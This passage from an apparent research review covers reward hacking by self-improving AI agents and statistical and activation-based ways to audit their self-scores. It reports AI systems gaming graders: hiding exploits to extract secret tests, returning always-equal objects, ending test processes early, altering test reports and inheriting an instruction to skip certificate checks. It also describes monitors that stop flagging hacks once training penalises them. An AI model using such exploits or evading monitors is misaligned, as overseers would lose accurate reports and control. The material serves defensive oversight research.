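The clearer prompt is a better test of whether a model knowingly cheats, but the model's understanding matters less if the aim is to train a good chess player. Rewarding wins under the original prompt would reinforce calling an engine, whether or not the model thought this was allowed. That would be reward hacking by the earlier definition, since the wins wouldn't reflect chess skill. The ambiguity also doesn't excuse the failure to mention the engine, since a player who thought engines were allowed could have said so.

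### How a flaw can reach the next round

If people choose the tasks, a fault in the scoring affects whatever share of tasks happens to trigger it, but an agent that writes its own tasks can produce more of them. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a challenger's questions are ambiguous, and training multiplies the odds of a question being ambiguous by 1.5 each round, because the solver's answers to such questions disagree and this earns the challenger high rewards. After ten rounds, 54% of the questions would be ambiguous. R-Zero's penalty for similar questions would slow this growth, but the solver would still be learning arbitrary answers to more and more questions, then voting on the answers for the next round.

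Flaws can also pass from one agent to the next through code and instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own method of making edits. The researchers planted tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning. The editing agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction didn't lower the system's score on the clean tasks, so the system had no reason to remove it.

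This shows directly that later agents can inherit a flaw, but the researchers had poisoned the benchmark on purpose. R-Zero's labels became less accurate without any sabotage, but its questions were also getting harder, so the drop doesn't show how much damage came from training on earlier mistakes. The o3 study found that the model became more sensitive to graders, but the experiment didn't examine tasks or tests that the model wrote itself.

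In the most worrying scenario, which combines these results, a large model that has learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly writes and checks the training tasks for its successor. The model's blind spots carry over into the tasks, the successor learns to exploit them, and it then writes the next set. Each step is plausible, but these experiments don't demonstrate the whole sequence. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own improvement process focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene.

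### How much a fixed outside check can do

Supporters of self-improvement trust checks that the agent can't influence. Zhao and colleagues say that feedback from a real environment, such as Python, helps prevent the hacking that affects learned reward models. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) proves that an agent can expect to improve if the combined noise in producing and checking its work is small enough, and advises developers to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". The proof gives only a sufficient condition, so it can't show that a particular agent has stopped improving because its verifier is weak.

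Checks of this kind also limit what an agent can learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves only at what its coding benchmarks measure. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, see such fixed, human-designed loops as an obstacle because the loops may stop working as agents become more capable or move to new tasks. They want agents to plan and evaluate more of their own learning, but they accept that oversight would have to develop alongside the agents. Their proposal would give agents control over some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed.

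Others doubt that current checks are strong enough even for today's models. Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that models are learning to game their grading. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* treats it as plausible that flawed training will produce misaligned motives, and tentatively proposes steering models towards a harmless form of reward-seeking in case it does.

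Both views can be right about different agents. The optimists' case is strongest for systems like Absolute Zero, because running a short, predictable program leaves little room for dispute about its output. Even there, Python checks only the answers, and Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote alarming reasoning. The warnings apply more strongly when an agent's work needs interpretation or its grader relies on records the agent can edit, as is the case for much of what people want large models to do. A designer can still let such an agent write practice tasks and propose changes to its code, but people should choose the final test tasks, a program outside the agent should record what the agent does, and the agent should have no say in which version replaces it.

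## Auditing a self-scoring agent with few labels

Even when people choose the final test tasks, they may be able to mark only a few hundred attempts, while the agent can score thousands with little effort. An auditor checking whether a rise in self-score is real can use both sets of scores. The auditor measures the average difference between the self-scores and the human marks on the labeled attempts, then corrects the average self-score over the larger set by that amount.

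### Correcting the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method. For N self-scored cases and a random audit of n labelled ones, the estimate of true performance is

estimate = (average self-score over the N cases) + (average of label minus self-score over the n audited cases)

and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the label-minus-score differences and σ_f that of the self-scores.

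Suppose an agent gives itself an average score of 0.90 over 10,000 cases. A person marks 200 random attempts as right (1) or wrong (0), and these marks minus the agent's scores average −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, plus or minus about 0.055. Nearly all of that margin comes from the audit, because the first term under the root is 0.0008 and the second is at most 0.000009.

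The 200 labels alone would have given a margin of 0.060. Reaching 0.055 with labels alone would have taken 234, so the 10,000 self-scores narrowed the margin as much as about 34 extra labels would have. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin would be 0.028, which would take about 940 labels without the self-scores. Inflation does no harm in itself, because the correction removes it, but the method gains little when the size of the error varies a lot from case to case. If an agent gives itself 1 every time, the margin is the same as with labels alone.

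Scores unrelated to quality can even widen the margin. Random scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 would make it 0.073. To prevent this, the auditor can multiply every self-score in the formula by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the scorer is biased. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data, so useless scores get a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels.

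Judging whether the agent improved takes two corrected estimates, one from before training and one from after. Suppose the self-score averaged 0.80 before training and an audit of the same size estimated true performance at 0.74. The self-score has since risen by 0.10, but the corrected estimate has risen by only 0.01, with a margin of about 0.078, so the auditor can't say that the agent improved. Marking both versions' attempts at the same 200 problems usually helps, because hard problems lower both results. If the two versions' differences have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the change falls to 0.055. Halving that margin would take 800 problems.

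### Which attempts to mark

The guarantee needs the audited cases to come from the same distribution as the rest. To see why, suppose the 10,000 cases fall into two groups. The agent scores 8,000 of them at 1.0 and gets 83% right. It scores the other 2,000 at 0.5 and gets 43% right. Overall, the self-score is still 0.90 and true performance 0.75. On average, these audits would give:

| 200 audited attempts | Average difference | Estimate |
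|---|---|---|
| Random, about 160 high-scoring and 40 low-scoring | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Only low-scoring | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| Only high-scoring | −0.17 | 0.73 |
| 180 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring, uncorrected | −0.16 | 0.74 |
| 180 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring, corrected | −0.15 | 0.75 |

Checking the attempts the agent is unsure about seems sensible, but here it overstates performance by eight points.

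An auditor may still want to mark more high-scoring attempts, since training favours whatever the evaluator overrates. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to correct for this. Each case i gets a known probability πᵢ of an audit, and each audited difference counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ [scoreᵢ + (labelᵢ − scoreᵢ) · auditedᵢ/πᵢ]

where auditedᵢ is 1 for marked cases and 0 for the rest. In the last row of the table, each high-scoring attempt stands for about 44 cases and each low-scoring one for 100.

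Zrnic and Candès recommend the opposite emphasis, collecting labels where a model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. In some of their experiments, this reduced the number of labels needed by over 80%. The method works if confidence tracks accuracy, but a self-scoring agent may have learned to be confident in its mistakes. Their uncertainty measure is zero for a prediction made with full confidence. Applied strictly to the example, it would never select a high-scoring attempt for marking and the estimate would be 0.89, so every attempt needs some real chance of being audited.

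The method also assumes that the scorer hasn't learned from the audit labels, because its errors on those cases would then look too small.

Each correction applies to one version of the agent. If the next version scores itself at 0.95, the old correction of −0.15 suggests a true performance of 0.80. But if the extra training taught the agent to exploit the evaluator and inflation has grown to 0.22, true performance is 0.73. The auditor therefore has to mark new attempts after every substantial change to the agent or its tasks, which takes little effort with an answer key.

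### What reuse costs

If people use an audit set to choose between versions, the chosen version's score on that set will tend to be too high. Suppose 20 saved versions are equally good and their audit errors are independent. The highest score will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.87 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 0.028, that is about 0.05, so a version that is right 75% of the time appears to be right 80% of the time. In about 40% of such comparisons, the winner's whole 95% interval lies above its true accuracy. Marking all the versions on the same problems makes their errors similar and shrinks the effect, but the winner still needs a fresh audit.

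Agents that improve themselves over hundreds of rounds constantly risk adopting useless changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The program picks the luckiest of several candidates, it runs so many tests that some give the wrong result, and later candidates adapt to the results of earlier ones. Standard corrections for multiple tests handle the first two but assume that the third doesn't happen.

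In one experiment, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover. Each method had 30 runs of 200 rounds, and each run reused one evaluation set throughout. A promotion counted as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate cases. With 2,000 evaluation cases, the worst method made 89 false promotions, or 20.7% of its promotions. A method that chose parents the way the Darwin Gödel Machine does made 34, or about 18%.

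Their own method, REUSE, tells the proposing model only which candidate won, if any, and never the scores. Later candidates can then depend on the evaluation set only through the list of past decisions, so the method can count every possible list and divide its allowance for error among them. With K candidates per round, a comparison in round t after p promotions gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

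where α is the allowed chance of any false promotion in the whole run and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p promotions in the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the tenth round after two promotions gets about two in a billion, half of which might go to the promotion test. If a candidate and the current version differ on 200 cases, the candidate must then win 143 of them. An ordinary 5% test would ask for 113.

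REUSE made no false promotions and finished 7.02 percentage points above the starting program. The simplest method, which promoted whichever candidate scored highest, made 75 false promotions and finished 7.04 points above the starting program. Its reused evaluation set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points. False promotions therefore did little damage to the end result in this experiment, though they made individual steps untrustworthy. The evidence comes from one small classification task.

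Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report more reassuring results in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, and the scores on the reused validation data stayed close to those on data the agents never saw. Telling the agents only whether each attempt beat the previous best worked as well as giving them the score. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, though, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

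They also exposed such gains by giving a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, then having it try to reproduce the result. It failed at all 38 inflated checkpoints and at 6 of the 64 others. A short summary can convey a good method but not an advantage that comes from memorised examples.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that ordinary reuse hardly inflated the final result. But their evaluation sets held thousands of cases, and with 200 labels, chance differences between versions are much larger. A general bound that Bertran and colleagues use shows how even light reuse widens the margin of error. For a plain average of 200 labels, the bound guarantees a margin of 0.10 for a single version chosen in advance. Ten yes-or-no answers about the set could lead the agent to any of 1,024 versions, which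 widens the margin to 0.16.

### Signs that need no labels

Between audits, a program can watch for symptoms at almost no cost.

| Sign | Trouble it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Answers that shrink to nothing or fill up with padding | Wrong answers of normal length |
| Repetition | Text that loops | Fluent, varied text built on the same mistake |
| Falling entropy | A model that is settling on a few outputs | Whether those outputs are right |
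| Disagreement between evaluators | A case on which at least one evaluator is wrong | Errors that all the evaluators share |

Length can also give false alarms. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores in one collection of machine-written summaries. Correcting a judge's preference for longer summaries made it worse at finding the best ones. Falling entropy is ambiguous too, because the sharpening that He and colleagues describe also lowers it in runs that are going well.

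Reading a few attempts reveals problems that counting can't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a monitor in which a language model reads three attempts from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. The monitor dates the start of hacking to the earliest suspicious step that is supported by evidence from later steps. But if a tenth of the attempts at a step contain a hack, a sample of three has only a 27% chance of including one.

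Agreement between evaluators is an unreliable substitute for labels because evaluators can agree on a wrong answer. Two prompts to one model use the same parameters, so a false belief that leads the model to a wrong answer will usually lead it to approve that answer. Different models often share beliefs too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every judge tested overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the judge accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own family.

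A simple formula from survey statistics shows how little a panel can add. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families were worth about two. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

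Changing the type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of automatic grader, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be the judges' errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two evaluators both accept a statement and its negation, they have accepted the same falsehood. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts shared contradictions to get a minimum for how often models err together. The count gives no maximum, because it misses cases where both evaluators accept the same false statement and reject its negation.

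### A monitor built before the hacking began

An auditor with access to a model's internal states can also monitor them for signs of reward hacking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (November 2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu asked whether a monitor built on an early version of a model could catch hacking that appeared only after more training.

The early version, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, wrote solutions to programming problems. The program that tested them had three known flaws. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early, or alter the test report. The prompt described all three and forbade their use. The early version exploited these flaws in 5 of 1,995 solutions. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the later version did so in 970.

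To build the monitor, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had Claude Sonnet 5 write about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code. About half used one of the exploits, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never mentioned any. They recorded the early model's internal states as it read these texts, then trained a small network to turn those states into a hacking score for each token. They froze this network and applied it to the later model's own solutions.

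When passages that only considered a hack were left out, a token from a hacking passage scored higher than an ordinary token 99.5% of the time. The monitor flagged a whole solution if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked solutions in the test and 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, including one that had settled on a hack but ended before giving a final answer.

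Half of the test solutions were hacked, which makes the alarm look more reliable than it would be early in a run, when hacks are rarer. If only 1% of 10,000 solutions were hacked, the same error rates would produce 100 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so a person would still have to check the flagged cases.

The study covers one small update to one model, one random seed for the monitor and three already known exploits. The researchers used the later model's outputs to choose the 0.7 threshold, and the people who designed the prompt for the example texts had read some of those outputs, so the test was not entirely blind. In a related experiment, the researchers used the monitor's score to steer the later model away from hacking as it wrote. This removed the three exploits, but one steered solution passed its tests by returning memorised answers in the right order.

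A monitor can also stop working when it becomes part of training. In other runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the model directly for high hacking scores. By step 720, the frozen monitors had stopped flagging any of the 278 hacked solutions when the trained models reread them. One type of monitor still ranked hacking tokens above ordinary ones almost perfectly, so a lower threshold might have made it useful again, but finding that threshold requires labelled cases. When the monitor's scores changed the reward instead, it still flagged nearly all of the hacked solutions, and hacking stayed rare in all three runs.

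*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports one run with a monitor-based penalty in which the model never hacked, yet the share of known hacks that the monitor could detect fell from 89% to 48%. The monitor had raised many false alarms at first, and training changed the model's internal states until the alarms stopped. An auditor should therefore keep one monitor out of training and regularly test it on known hacks.

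### Before accepting a rise

Pu and colleagues point out that a system that can revise its own evaluation criteria may score higher only because the measure has changed. If it can also edit the procedures for auditing it or restoring an earlier version, people may be unable to undo the damage. An acceptance check therefore establishes what the system can edit before considering its score.

| Question | Answer needed to accept the rise |
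|---|---|
| Who can change the evaluator? | Only named people. The agent can't edit the scoring code, the judging prompt, the logs they read, or the audit and rollback procedures. |
| Did one evaluator score both versions? | Yes. If the evaluator changed, it has rescored the old version's attempts. |
| What did the designer hold out? | A random sample of the agent's current work that nobody used to train the agent, tune the evaluator or choose a version. |
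| How often has anyone used that sample? | Only for this decision, or the margin allows for every earlier use. |
| Did true performance rise? | The interval for the corrected change lies entirely above zero. If it includes zero, the audit hasn't shown an improvement. |
| What do the highest-scoring mistakes have in common? | Someone has read them and found no shared cause. |
| What triggers an extra audit? | Any label-free warning, or a jump in self-score that nobody can explain. |
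| What triggers a halt? | A confirmed fall in held-out accuracy, an unapproved change to anything in the first row, or a missed audit. The designer wrote these rules down before training. |
| Who can halt the run? | A named person who can stop it and restore an earlier version without going through the agent. |
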